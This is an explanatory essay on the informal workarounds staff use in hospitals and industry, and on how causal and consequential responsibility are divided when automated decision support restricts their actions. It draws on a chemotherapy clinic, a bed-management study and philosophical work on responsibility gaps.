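# Informal workarounds and the allocation of responsibility when automated decision support replaces human judgement

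## A chemotherapy clinic and the problem it shows

People in hospitals, control rooms and public offices often keep a service running through informal arrangements that the written procedure leaves out. Many of them now work with decision support, software that recommends, ranks, schedules or restricts decisions that a person would otherwise make unaided. Because its permissions and required steps determine who may do what, the software can block an informal arrangement the service depended on, while the same staff remain accountable for the result. Computer scientists and sociologists encountered this problem when they observed people working with large computer systems in air traffic control, banking, steelmaking and medicine. One of their cases, from a cancer clinic, raises most of the disputed questions.

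### The unsigned order

*Introduction* (Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury, 2007), the opening chapter of a book on responsibility and dependable systems, takes the case of a chemotherapy clinic from studies in which observers watched hospital staff at work. An oncology consultant, the senior doctor in charge of a patient's cancer treatment, prescribed a mixture of drugs for each patient and had to arrange for the drugs to be ready for every session. A junior doctor could run the session, and the assisting nurse kept the patient's records.

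Consultants were busy and often forgot to order the drugs. Without them, the clinic had to cancel the session and book another, which distressed patients who were often very ill. So the staff devised a routine. The day before a patient was due, a nurse checked whether the consultant had ordered the drugs. If not, the nurse sent the pharmacy an unsigned order, which the pharmacy staff knowingly accepted. When the consultant was available, a signed prescription replaced it.

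Only the consultant had the right to place that order, but the nurse placed it with the pharmacy's help, and the patient kept the appointment. The nurse and pharmacy bent the rule requiring a prescriber's signature. The chapter leaves open the important question of whether the signature always arrived before the patient received the drugs.

The signature matters to patient care. *Evaluation of clinical interventions made by pharmacists in chemotherapy preparation* lists problems that pharmacists caught while screening orders for cancer drugs, including a course ordered seven days too early, a miscalculated dose, and an order that no doctor had signed. An expert panel graded the unsigned order "very significant" for patient care, and a medical consultant graded it "significant". They gave the same grades to a carboplatin order that needed a different dose because of the patient's poor kidney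 function. Doctors have also disagreed about which doctors should prescribe. *Towards quality control in cancer chemotherapy*, a survey of hospital chemotherapy units by Woodman and colleagues, describes the grade of medical staff authorised to write prescriptions as the most contentious issue. That dispute was about grades of doctor and did not extend to nurses such as the one in the clinic.

In some hospitals, the order could perhaps have waited until the morning. *Reducing Chemotherapy Waiting Times in the Ambulatory Setting of a Tertiary Cancer Centre* describes a centre where the longest delay came from ordering, reviewing and preparing drugs for patients who saw a doctor on the day of treatment. The centre then concentrated on making drugs in advance for morning appointments, and the median wait before those treatments was 45 minutes, against 83 in the control group. A late order there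 meant a longer wait, but in the clinic that Dobson and colleagues describe, a missing order meant that the patient lost the session. The value of the nurse's check therefore depended partly on how fast the pharmacy could work.

### Fault, error and failure

People who work with complex technology for a common purpose form a sociotechnical system. The clinic was one before anybody proposed new software for it. Its doctors, nurses and pharmacists kept records, filled in prescription forms and prepared drugs so that patients would get treatment on the right day.

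The nurse protected the system's dependability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines this as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Its working test is whether the system avoids failures more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. The paper also distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. A fault is the cause to which someone attributes the error after investigating it.

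In the clinic, the failure would be the cancelled session. The error is the missing order, which can remain in the system for a day or more without any patient noticing. The fault is the consultant's lapse or, to someone less inclined to blame the consultant, a division of work that leaves a vital task to one overstretched person. Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* describes this weakness as a combination of overload and fragility. Overload means that the holder of a responsibility lacks the resources to meet it. Fragility means that nobody else can take over, although in the clinic the nurse did so unofficially.

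The nurse's routine prevented the error from causing a failure. The check detected the error, and the unsigned order meant that the drugs would be ready. Engineers call this fault tolerance, meaning that the system avoids failure even though the fault remains. The routine did not make the consultant more likely to remember next time, and a consultant who never sees a session cancelled has one less reason to try.

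Whether the routine counts as a repair also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An unsigned order is an error within the pharmacy's own process, exactly the kind a screening pharmacist should stop, but within the clinic as a whole it is a recovery from a worse error. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this, remarking that repair can count as fault tolerance within a larger system that includes the people who do the repairing. Dobson and colleagues go further and hold that failure is a matter of judgement where people are concerned, and that competent judges may differ on it. Anyone who claims that a practice makes a hospital more dependable therefore has to say which system they mean and who is judging it.

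### What counts as a workaround

Here, a workaround is an informal practice that departs from the prescribed procedure or the software's intended use to get the work done. Researchers use the term more loosely. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, reviewed 84 papers on information systems and found the term applied to such different phenomena that they doubt some of the field's theoretical findings. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, found that only 17 of the 58 studies they reviewed defined the term. Their own definition covers behaviour that gets round an obstacle to reach a goal "or to achieve it more readily", and that last phrase makes it broad enough to include many practices that do little for the patient.

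The argument about dependability needs a narrower class that excludes overrides, errors and sabotage. An override is a decision to depart from the software's recommendation by a route the software provides. If an ordering program had a button for urgent cases and a box for the reason, a nurse who pressed the button would be making an override, and the program would record it. An error in the everyday sense is unintended, as when a nurse who is trying to follow the procedure orders drugs for the wrong patient. Sabotage is meant to cause harm. Debono and colleagues excluded malicious acts from their review, but Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk report that some writers on information systems treat workarounds as a form of resistance that can extend to sabotage. Others reject that link, and nothing about the clinic suggests resistance.

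A shortcut taken for convenience is harder to distinguish from a workaround, because the act can be the same. One pharmacist accepts an unsigned order so that a sick patient can have treatment tomorrow, and another does so because chasing consultants is tedious. The paperwork is identical, so a researcher who counts workarounds from records alone will count both.

Whether a practice counts as a workaround also depends on whether the organisation has made it official. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* notes that organisations rarely acknowledge these practices, but that some later become official procedure. If the hospital had written the day-before check and the provisional order into its rules, they would no longer have been a workaround, even if nobody in the clinic had changed what they did.

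### The imagined software

Dobson and colleagues treat a role, such as that of a ward nurse or a consultant, as a set of responsibilities that go together. They complain that many designers of information systems treat it instead as a set of capabilities, such as what a person may read or enter. They argue that people's responsibilities should determine which capabilities they get. When a system denies people a capability that their responsibilities call for, they tend to find another way. For example, a ward sister may keep a vacated bed off the hospital's database to hold it for an expected patient.

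Any program that grants permissions thus contains assumptions about who does what. These assumptions are its built-in responsibility model, which it enforces through permissions, required steps and workflows. Dobson and colleagues say they met such models at every site they studied, and they find three defects: an organisation may be unable to adjust the model to the particular setting, the model rarely copes with responsibilities that shift with the task, and it does not distinguish doing a task from answering for its outcome. The claim about every site is strong, and the chapter argues for it mainly from the clinic, with references to the group's earlier fieldwork. *What's my role?* (2024) extends this kind of responsibility modelling to safety-critical systems that use AI.

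Dobson and colleagues then consider what might happen if the hospital automated the ordering of chemotherapy. A secure system would allow the consultant, but not the nurse, to prescribe. The nurse could presumably still check the day before and see that no order existed, but would find it difficult to do anything about it. They write that workarounds would become harder, although staff would surely be ingenious enough to find some.

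This is a thought experiment. Observers documented the unsigned orders, but the software exists only in the chapter's hypothetical. The software is also a very mild case of decision support, since it only restricts what staff can do and does not recommend drugs or calculate doses. Dobson and colleagues offer a prediction, but almost any outcome would fit it as stated. If staff stop working around the system, that can be explained by the software blocking them, and if they carry on, by their ingenuity. A useful test needs a more definite prediction, such as more cancelled sessions after the change, or new workarounds that carry more risk than the old one.

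An ordering program might make the nurse's routine unnecessary by reminding consultants of tomorrow's patients, or staff might recreate the routine inside the software. Debono and colleagues cite a study of a computerised patient record in which doctors wrote orders on paper, nurses typed them in, and the doctors signed the entries afterwards. This is close to the clinic's practice, and it was possible because the software accepted a nurse's entry and let a doctor sign it later. Where software blocks such entries, people may turn to worse workarounds. The same review mentions nurses who borrowed access codes and posted them where colleagues could easily see them. A nurse who ordered chemotherapy under a consultant's code would save the session, but the record would name the wrong person, whereas the unsigned paper order at least showed that a signature was missing.

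It is also not obvious that the software should reserve prescribing for consultants. UK law now allows suitably trained nurses to prescribe independently. *Are nurse-led chemotherapy clinics really nurse-led?* reports on a researcher's observations of 13 such nurses in 61 consultations at four hospitals. All had training in prescribing, yet consultants often wrote the clinic protocols and limited the medicines that nurses could prescribe independently. The chemotherapy nurses could not adjust a dose or postpone a treatment. Advanced nurse practitioners, who worked closely with consultants on a particular group of cancers, had far more freedom. Some nurses, frustrated that doctors referred so few patients to them, covertly diverted patients from the doctors' clinics into their own. The boundary between the doctors' and nurses' roles was set locally and still disputed. A program with one fixed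 rule about who may prescribe would have suited some of those clinics and obstructed others.

### Three questions for the evidence

The clinic makes it plausible that such practices make systems more dependable, but the chapter gives no count of sessions saved or orders that went wrong. Debono and colleagues found no study that had measured a benefit of workarounds for patient safety. They did find a study in which nurses who did not check a patient's identity were more likely to make a mistake in giving intravenous drugs.

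Automation may block these practices, make them unnecessary, or drive them somewhere less visible. A hospital that looks only at its own software's records could conclude that the practices have been blocked when they have only become harder to see.

Who is responsible when automation does remove these workarounds? Suppose the software refuses the nurse's order and the patient misses the session. The consultant forgot, the nurse knew, and the hospital chose a system that left the nurse no way to act.

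## Theory: doing a task and answering for its outcome

The consultant, the nurse and the hospital all bear some responsibility for the patient's missed session, but not in the same sense. Dobson and colleagues distinguish two senses. Causal responsibility is a duty to make something happen, prevent it, or maintain a state of affairs. Consequential responsibility means answering for the result and taking the blame or credit for it. The same person often has both, so people rarely need to tell them apart in everyday work. The distinction matters when one person does a task and another answers for it, or when a computer does the task.

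### Processes, goals and authorities

Sommerville illustrates the difference with the security of a building. A janitor has to check every two hours, outside working hours, that the doors are locked. This is a causal responsibility, and it attaches to a process that one could write down as a series of steps. The security officer is responsible for the building's security as a whole, which is too broad to write down as steps, so Sommerville restates it as goals: intruders stay out, authorised people get in, and the security equipment and procedures cause no injury or damage. Judging whether the officer has done the job requires evidence for each goal, such as a log of who came and went or a report of doors found unlocked.

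Suppose the janitor checks every door on time and a burglar comes in through the roof. The janitor has done his task. The officer has missed the goal but may not deserve blame. For Sommerville, that depends on whether the officer did everything one could expect. If the officer followed the procedures and something external caused the failure, the blame may pass to whoever designed or authorised the procedures. An officer who ignored them without good reason should probably take the blame.

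This rule is hard on people who rely on workarounds. The nurse in the chemotherapy clinic who sent the pharmacy an unsigned order had departed from procedure, so she would have had to justify herself if the drugs were wrong. If she had noticed the missing order and done nothing, she would have broken no prescribing rule, but the patient would have missed the session.

Software can hold a causal responsibility. In a hospital that Sommerville describes, the bed database had the task of supplying details of free beds, as a clerk might. Only a person, a role or an organisation can hold consequential responsibility, because nobody can sensibly blame a component. Dobson and colleagues think that when people blame a computer, they often mean no more than "whoever was to blame, it wasn't me". If "the computer" includes the people who specified, built and bought it, then blaming it places the fault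 somewhere among them without establishing whose it was.

A person can also delegate a causal responsibility. Sommerville's example is a university admissions officer who leaves applicants with standard qualifications to a secretary and deals with the unusual ones. The officer still answers for the admissions the secretary handles, and for the choice to delegate them. Dobson and colleagues hold that people cannot normally delegate consequential responsibility, though it may sometimes pass to someone else. They give little argument for this, but a reason is easy to find. Another person can fulfil a duty to act, such as a duty to lock a door, but answerability is owed to somebody, like a debt, and people cannot usually release themselves from a debt by naming someone else to pay it.

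Dobson and colleagues treat responsibility as a relation between two roles, a holder and an authority, with regard to some state of affairs. The holder owes the responsibility to the authority, a person or body that judges whether the holder has discharged it. For a consequential responsibility, the authority assigns blame or praise, and needs enough information to do so fairly. For a causal responsibility, Sommerville also has the authority decide who takes over if the holder is unavailable. In the clinic, the nurse and the pharmacist decided that between themselves. This may be the best objection to what they did, and it has little to do with whether the patient benefited.

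A person can also answer to several authorities whose demands conflict. A doctor is responsible to the patient, the practice, the health service and society. In the hospital Sommerville describes, ward nurses were responsible to an administrative manager for updating the bed database. But their own managers were nurses with clinical concerns, and the administrator could not order them to put the database first. A computer system that records only that "the nurse" updates the bed database omits that two managers may want different things from her.

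### A minister and a junior doctor

Dobson and colleagues use ministerial responsibility to show that different people can hold the two kinds of responsibility. Under this doctrine, a minister takes responsibility for their government department's errors, including those they knew nothing about. If an official pays a benefit to the wrong person, the official had causal responsibility for paying it correctly, but the minister has consequential responsibility and may have to explain the error to Parliament.

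The distinction fits the case, and it also shows how little consequential responsibility demands of its holder. Dobson and colleagues accept that the person who answers for a failure may have had no agency over it. They justify this on the grounds that people who will have to answer for failures have a reason to see that everything possible is done to prevent them or recover from them. The arrangement would be unfair if it served only to supply someone to blame. A minister can act by demanding better checks, moving staff or asking for more money. If the minister could do none of these things, holding the minister answerable would no longer protect the people who depend on the department.

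Sommerville describes something close to this among ordinary managers. A manager may have to cut a department's costs while someone at the centre of the organisation makes all the decisions about staff. He calls this responsibility without authority, though he uses "authority" in the everyday sense of power over other people's work. He notes that it is common in government and the public sector, so it can arise without software.

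A junior doctor on night duty has to ensure that patients who get worse receive proper treatment. When a case is beyond the junior's competence, the junior must call a more experienced doctor to take over responsibility for the patient. Sommerville calls this divided responsibility, because responsibility falls to different people in different circumstances. He distinguishes it from delegation, in which the person who hands over a task still answers for it.

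The senior doctor who takes over seems to become answerable for the treatment from then on. If so, this is one of the occasional cases in which consequential responsibility passes to someone else. The junior still answers for the timing of the call, and the handover does not excuse calling too late. The rule that divides the responsibility also leaves the junior to judge when a case has become too difficult, since only the junior is there to see it.

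If the senior advises by telephone and the junior enters the prescription, a system that identifies the prescriber by login will name only the junior. The record would correctly show who carried out the task, but it might mislead an inquiry about who decided on the treatment.

### One term with two meanings

So far, causal responsibility has meant a duty. Dobson and colleagues use the term differently when they discuss "fault", where causal responsibility rests with the actor who performed the erroneous action. In their example, a train driver passes a red signal and causes an accident. The driver is causally at fault, but the blame may lie with the operating company, perhaps because it failed to train the driver properly.

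Having a duty to do something is different from having done something wrong, and either can occur without the other. A stranger who pulls a train's emergency brake for fun has caused a delay without having had any duty to run the train. In the clinic, the consultant had the duty to order the drugs, while the nurse entered the order. If the order is never entered, the consultant still had the duty, but the failure is an omission rather than an erroneous act. If software rejects the nurse's order, the rejection helps to cause the missed session even though the program worked exactly as its designers intended. Here, "causal responsibility" keeps its first meaning, a duty to act, and "cause" means contributing to an outcome.

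In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate being responsible for doing a task from being responsible for its outcome. They start from a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and distinguish four senses in which an actor can be responsible for an event: causal, role, legal and moral.

In their causal sense, an actor is responsible for an event just by being a cause of it, even if not the main one. Their test is that a cause must be a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the event. By this test, the consultant's lapse, the software's refusal and the pharmacy's need for notice could all be causes of the cancelled session. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and the moral and legal duties that go with a role.

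An actor who is legally liable can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. In common law systems, an actor is liable for negligence only if they owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty.

Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into authorship and accountability. An actor is the author of an event if the actor helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To be accountable, and so deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

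| Sense in Porter and colleagues | What it means | Nearest term in the 2007 texts | Can software hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being a cause of the event | "Causal responsibility" in the discussion of fault | Yes |
| Role | Having tasks or duties that go with a role | Causal responsibility as a duty to act | Tasks only |
| Legal | Being open to punishment or a claim for compensation | Part of consequential responsibility | No |
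| Moral | Being the author of the event, and open to blame for it | Part of consequential responsibility | No |

The match is imperfect because consequential responsibility begins before anything has gone wrong. The security officer already answers for the building on a quiet night, so this responsibility overlaps with the duties that Porter and colleagues place under roles. It also covers political answerability, which is missing from their list. A minister who could not have known about an official's mistake is not morally accountable for it on their conditions, and may not be legally liable either, but still has to answer for it politically. The nearest legal parallel they mention is vicarious liability, under which an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong.

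The 2007 pair helps people planning a system work out who will do what and who will answer for it. It is less useful for deciding whether the arrangement is fair, for which Porter and colleagues provide tests. A role's tasks should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. An overloaded consultant could argue that ordering every patient's drugs on time was not achievable, which would turn attention to the hospital that arranged the work. The nurse has a stronger defence. If the software rejected her order and she had no other way to place it, she could not have chosen otherwise, so she is not morally responsible for the missed session, even if she has to answer for it in a complaints procedure.

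### The argument step by step

The 2007 texts suggest an argument about automation that runs as follows:

1. People's duties shift with circumstances.
2. Software fixes those duties by role, through permissions and required steps.
3. Staff make up the difference informally.
4. Software that enforces its rules at the moment of action blocks these repairs.
5. Answerability for the outcome stays where it was.

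Two conclusions are supposed to follow. The first is that the service becomes less dependable, which also assumes that the informal repairs did more good than harm. The second is that people answer for outcomes they can no longer influence. Someone could accept either conclusion and reject the other.

The best supported of these claims is that duties shift. Dobson and colleagues observed this in their fieldwork, and remark that it is uncommon only where people work to rule and refuse any task outside a narrow job description. The junior doctor's call to a senior is an everyday example. The hospital foresaw this shift and made a rule for it, and a designer could build such a rule into a program. Shifts cause trouble when nobody foresaw them, or when they depend on a judgement nobody can fully specify. Dobson and colleagues say that people find it difficult to describe what they really do,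 which is a reason to expect some troublesome shifts in most workplaces but does not show how many there are.

Software need not fix duties so rigidly. A different ordering program could let a nurse enter a provisional order and stop the pharmacy from releasing the drugs until a consultant signed it. This would keep the routine and add a safeguard that the paper version may have lacked. The argument therefore applies to a common way of designing software, not to automation in general.

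Dobson and colleagues blame the clinic's trouble on the assumption that whoever answers for a prescription must also draw it up and sign it. If a hospital separates these roles, a nurse can do the paperwork while the consultant still answers for the treatment. This idea is useful, but it leaves out the decision about which drugs to give and at what dose. A signature is evidence that somebody competent made that decision. If the consultant has already settled the treatment and only the order is missing, a nurse can safely draw it up. But if the patient's kidneys have worsened since the last session, the consultant may not yet have decided on the treatment, and copying the previous order could do harm.

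When staff make an informal repair to help one patient, they can disadvantage another. Nurses in Sommerville's hospital held back a vacated bed so that a patient's knee operation would not be cancelled, which meant the hospital could not give the bed to someone else, whose need may have been greater. The nurses thought they were doing the right thing by their patient, and perhaps they were, but this did not necessarily make the hospital as a whole more dependable.

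Whether software blocks such repairs depends on how it enforces its rules. The clinic already had a rule that only a consultant could prescribe, but the unsigned order got through because the pharmacist applying the rule could decide to accept it for a patient due the next day. A program that rejects every unsigned order would prevent that decision. A program that accepted the order and flagged it for a manager to review later would allow the repair and make it visible. Even a strict program controls only the actions that pass through it, so the nurse might still telephone the pharmacy.

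The way organisations change gives some support to the claim that answerability stays where it was. People can renegotiate causal responsibilities among themselves, as the nurse and pharmacist did. Sommerville says that changing who holds a consequential responsibility is often harder, because managers must agree and, in regulated settings, perhaps an outside body too. A hospital can therefore install a program that immediately changes who can do a task without anyone reconsidering who answers for it.

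The clinic is a poor example of this, however. The consultant answers for the patient's treatment and, with the imagined software, loses help but can still order the drugs. The nurse can no longer order them, but she never formally answered for the order. She is professionally responsible for seeing that patients get proper and timely care, and a manager might ask her why she let the session fail. But if she had followed the procedure and the software had refused her, the blame would fall elsewhere under Sommerville's own rule.

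The hospital's bed manager would be a better example, because the person who loses the power to act would also be the one who has to answer for the outcome. She had the consequential responsibility for finding beds for incoming patients, though an admissions secretary normally allocated them from the database. When the database showed no free beds, the manager took over the search. She did not trust the figures, so she called the wards, renegotiated planned admissions and sometimes walked round the hospital looking for an empty bed. Suppose new software had allowed her to assign only beds that the database listed as free. She would still have had to answer for the waiting patients, but could no longer have given them the unlisted beds she found.

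### Could a reminder do the nurse's job?

Automation may make a repair unnecessary. If consultants forget to order drugs, a program can remind them the day before each session, and then the nurse has nothing to repair. The theory allows this, because checking for missing orders is a causal responsibility, which software can hold. A reminder might do it better than a nurse, since it works when the ward is busy and whether or not a colleague has already looked. It also deals with the cause of the problem, which the nurse's routine did not. If forgetfulness was the only problem, the objection seems to me correct, and the clinic should have the reminder.

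However, a reminder gives a busy consultant one more message to read, and it will not help if the consultant is operating all afternoon or off sick. The nurse could see that a consultant had not responded and do something else. A program could do this too, by passing the alert to another doctor or letting a nurse place a provisional order. But the hospital would then have arranged for somebody else to take over when the usual person cannot act, as the theory recommends.

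The bed database is a harder case. Sommerville reports fieldwork showing that the hospital needed more than an accurate record, and that reminders to update the database would not have provided one. Some updates were late because patients needed attention first, and a reminder might have helped a little with those. Others were missing because nurses were deliberately holding beds. They knew the database was out of date, so reminding them would have achieved nothing. The bed manager, a former nurse, knew about the practice and did not regard the inaccuracies as a problem. When she found an empty bed, she discussed with the ward nurses whether to release it. Even the hospital's administrators recognised that this was often the best way to balance patients' needs against administrative ones.

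Sommerville concludes that it was probably impossible to design a process that kept the database accurate at all times. That may be too strong, because sensors in the beds could have reported which ones were empty, whatever the nurses entered. But someone would still have had to choose between the expected patient and the one already waiting for the bed, and the sensors would have taken away the nurses' means of settling that conflict. A reminder can therefore replace a repair that makes up for a lapse of memory, but not one that settles a conflict between duties.

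### When nobody seems answerable

Some philosophers have a different worry, that automation leaves nobody who can fairly answer for a harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, bases this worry on control. He argues that people can justly be held responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The instructions for an ordinary machine transfer control from its maker to its user. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

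Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings, and nobody had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap and expects such gaps to multiply, because he thinks society will not give up the machines.

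Matthias gives two reasons to doubt that having a human expert check a machine's output would close the gap. Discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer, he says such programs exist for places that have no expert, and that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. This does not hold for much decision support, which people use to help an expert who is present. His second reason applies more widely. He argues that a person cannot supervise a machine that works too fast to follow or has better information than its supervisor.

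Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that people can be responsible for a course of events they do not control. Somebody with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, weighs it and decides to drive is responsible if they have a seizure and hit a cyclist, even though they could not control the steering wheel at that moment. They argue that the same holds for a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and for the owner of a self-driving car. Nobody can predict the particular accident, but users know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen.

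Matthias could reply that the epileptic driver did have control when deciding whether to drive. That would narrow his responsibility gap considerably without removing it, and Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain where the consequences were unforeseeable. Their argument works best for people who chose the technology. A ward nurse seldom chooses the hospital's software, so by this reasoning the managers who bought it are better candidates for responsibility than she is.

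Twenty years after Matthias's paper, Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck. The parents may ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. He holds that people are answerable in this way if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

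By this standard, an accident with an AI system makes many people answerable. Kiener describes a car whose software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. The engineer and the owner are each answerable for the whole accident, because a person is no less answerable when others are too. Testers, regulators and executives may also be answerable.

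Kiener recognises that this abundance creates a dilemma, because holding all these people to account is impractical and picking out only a few is arbitrary and unjust. He also considers the objection that blame is still missing, and replies that once people have a fair and workable way of making each other answer, it is unclear why they would need blame too, except where an inquiry finds somebody at fault. This is persuasive for victims who mainly want an explanation, but less so for those who want somebody punished. It also depends heavily on having a fair and workable scheme, which his own dilemma shows is hard to build.

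### Gaps and mismatches

In a true responsibility gap, even perfect knowledge would reveal nobody to hold responsible. It is easy to confuse this with cases where somebody is responsible but people lack knowledge. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum on the pavement. Whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand, but is long gone and cannot be identified. They also discuss the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after a series of failures by different people. Several of them were responsible, but it was hard to say how much each was responsible for.

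The argument about workarounds concerns a mismatch between who can act and who answers for the outcome. It is clear who answers, but that person lacks the means to affect the outcome, or somebody else has them. This can happen even with very simple software, such as a program that lets only consultants prescribe. The program does not learn, and its behaviour is predictable. On Matthias's account, it belongs with the older kind of programming, in which the programmer controls every detail and can rightly answer for the machine's mistakes. There is therefore no responsibility gap, but the program can still take from staff the means of doing what others expect of them.

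The two problems need different remedies. Matthias notes that when no one is at fault, society can share the cost through taxes or insurance. Kiener suggests that people in a suitable position might volunteer to take responsibility, so that others could call on them without being arbitrary. Neither step would help a bed manager whose software stopped her from assigning an empty bed. She would need the power to assign it, or her hospital would have to make somebody else answer for the waiting patients.

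An attempt to close a gap can also create a mismatch. If a hospital worries that nobody will answer for a program's recommendations, it can require a doctor to approve each one. Each decision then has a named doctor, who may lack the time or information to judge it. Porter and colleagues warn that clinicians in this position can become "liability sinks", who absorb the legal liability for a system's errors because they are the easiest people to sue. The moral counterpart is the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control.

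Porter and colleagues cite a study advising that, until product liability law changes, health services should use AI tools only if they present information without recommending what to do. That would leave more of the judgement with the doctor who has to answer for it. It would not help the nurse with the unsigned order, because the program that stops her makes no recommendations.

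## Field studies of staff who keep computer systems working

In the hospital in Sommerville's bed study, ward nurses sometimes left an empty bed marked as occupied, and the bed manager knew they did. An organisation chart would include the nurses and the bed manager, but it would not show this. Researchers learned it through ethnography, a method in which a social scientist spends time in a workplace and watches how people do their jobs.

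### Watching people at work

Dobson and colleagues think analysts miss a great deal when they work out who is responsible for what in the usual way, by interviewing the person in each role on the organisation chart. Charts simplify, and people struggle to describe duties that they perform without thinking or take on only when a particular task comes up. Sommerville adds that people may forget some of their responsibilities when asked about them. Staff also take a risk by telling a stranger about a practice that breaks the rules. Their organisation may also prefer to leave responsibilities vague, because people can shift the blame after a failure if nobody has written down who answers for it.

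An ethnographer may stay for a few days, several months or years, taking notes, making recordings and collecting documents, and then writes a detailed narrative of the work. In the projects that Dobson and colleagues describe, fieldwork alternated with design. The ethnographer told the designers what happened on site, and they modelled who was responsible for what. The ethnographer criticised the model and returned to the site with questions that arose from it. Eventually the team could show the model to the staff, who might still correct it.

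Dobson and colleagues overstate the case when they call the resulting accounts unbiased because their observers do not try to fit what they see into a social theory. Observers still choose what to write down, and the group took up ethnography expecting it to reveal how people worked around problems with computers. Researchers who look for workarounds will probably notice them, and may have less to write about a shift on which the software worked well. This makes it harder to tell how typical the events they describe were, though it is no reason to doubt that those events took place.

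### Finding a bed

The hospital had to find beds for planned and emergency patients, and patients were not supposed to spend more than a few hours in a holding area. It could make room for emergencies by postponing routine operations or sending patients home early, but it also had a waiting-time target for routine surgery and could lose money for missing it. Sommerville points out that a patient who had waited almost the maximum time to have an ingrowing toenail removed might therefore get a bed before someone who needed a more serious and urgent operation.

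The hospital's bed database was rarely accurate, but this usually did no harm. If it showed six free beds and there were really five or seven, the next patient still got one. The errors mattered when the database showed no free beds, because there might be an empty one somewhere. Sommerville does not discuss the opposite case, in which the database shows one free bed and the ward has none, but that would presumably cause trouble too.

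Nurses updated the database late when patients needed attention, and they also deliberately held beds for people due for planned surgery, whom they often remembered from earlier stays. A knee replacement might be routine for the hospital, but it made a large difference to an elderly person's life, and a cancellation was very distressing.

When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager sometimes had to walk the wards, and finding a bed took more than counting empty ones. *Vignette 3* (Clarke and colleagues, 2002), drawn from the hospital fieldwork, describes a ward board with a metal slot for each bed, which held a card with the patient's details. A straight card meant that the patient was staying, and a diagonal one meant that the patient was due to leave after seeing a consultant, physiotherapist or social worker. A directorate manager, who ran a group of wards day to day, once counted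 the patients and had to count again when she saw the diagonal cards. She asked the ward sister when those patients would leave, and asked the physiotherapist whether anyone else might be fit to go that day. The sister also pointed out two patients who were close to death, though she could not say when their beds would become free. The manager eventually established that there would be enough beds.

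Much of the information she collected was a forecast that depended on a physiotherapist's opinion or a visit that had not yet happened. A database that lists each bed as free or occupied cannot record forecasts, however promptly nurses update it. Better software could record expected departures, but someone would still have to get the physiotherapist's opinion.

The bed manager discussed held beds with the nurses but didn't overrule them, which was a sensible way to divide the decision. The nurses knew the patient they were expecting, and she knew how many others were waiting across the hospital. This also meant that her search partly made up for a problem the nurses had created. If they had reported every vacancy at once, she would have had less searching to do, though the knee patient would have lost some protection. The held bed and the search may both have helped make the hospital dependable,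 but holding the bed made the search more necessary.

Holding a bed helped the patient with the bad knee at the expense of someone in the holding area, who did not know the bed was empty. Sommerville lists two goals for bed management, to give patients a bed within an hour of admission and to make the most effective use of the beds, and notes that they can conflict. Holding a bed serves the first goal for one patient but conflicts with the second. Because nurses often knew the planned patients from previous stays, the practice may also have favoured people who had been in hospital before over newcomers.

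Sommerville gives no figures for how long held beds stood empty or what happened to the patients who could have used them. They may have gone to the wrong ward. Goulding's (2011) doctoral thesis reports that almost all hospitals in the UK's National Health Service regularly put patients on clinically unsuitable wards when the right one is full. Goulding set out to investigate the hypothesis that this made patients more susceptible to harm. It is unknown whether holding beds led to anyone being put on an unsuitable ward in Sommerville's hospital.

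Allen (2015), in *Inside ‘bed management’*, studied a UK site where nurses at every level helped decide who got a bed. Allen found that the work was spread among many people, who matched patients to beds as they went along, whereas policymakers described a rational process under central control. Allen calls this a form of rationing. It mostly followed no explicit criteria, and there was often no identifiable moment when somebody granted or refused a bed.

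This makes the nurses' discretion harder to defend. Even if their choices were often better than the database's default, a patient who waits because a nurse quietly held a bed cannot challenge the decision or ask anyone to explain it. The authority (in Sommerville's sense) that is supposed to judge whether the nurse acted well cannot do so if it never learns of the choice.

### Taking over from the scheduler in a steel mill

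*Dependable Red Hot Action* (Clarke, Hughes and colleagues, 2003) studies operators in a steel plant's roughing mill, which reduces hot slabs to rough plates before a finishing mill completes the rolling. The fieldwork covered all three daily shifts and operators with different amounts of experience. A slab starts to cool as soon as it leaves the furnace, so operators have less time to negotiate than hospital staff do when a patient is in a holding area.

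The furnace heated each slab to around 1,250°C. The roughing mill then passed it back and forth between two heavy rollers, narrowing the gap for each pass. The operator first rolled the slab to the width of the finished plate, then turned it 90 degrees and rolled it for length.

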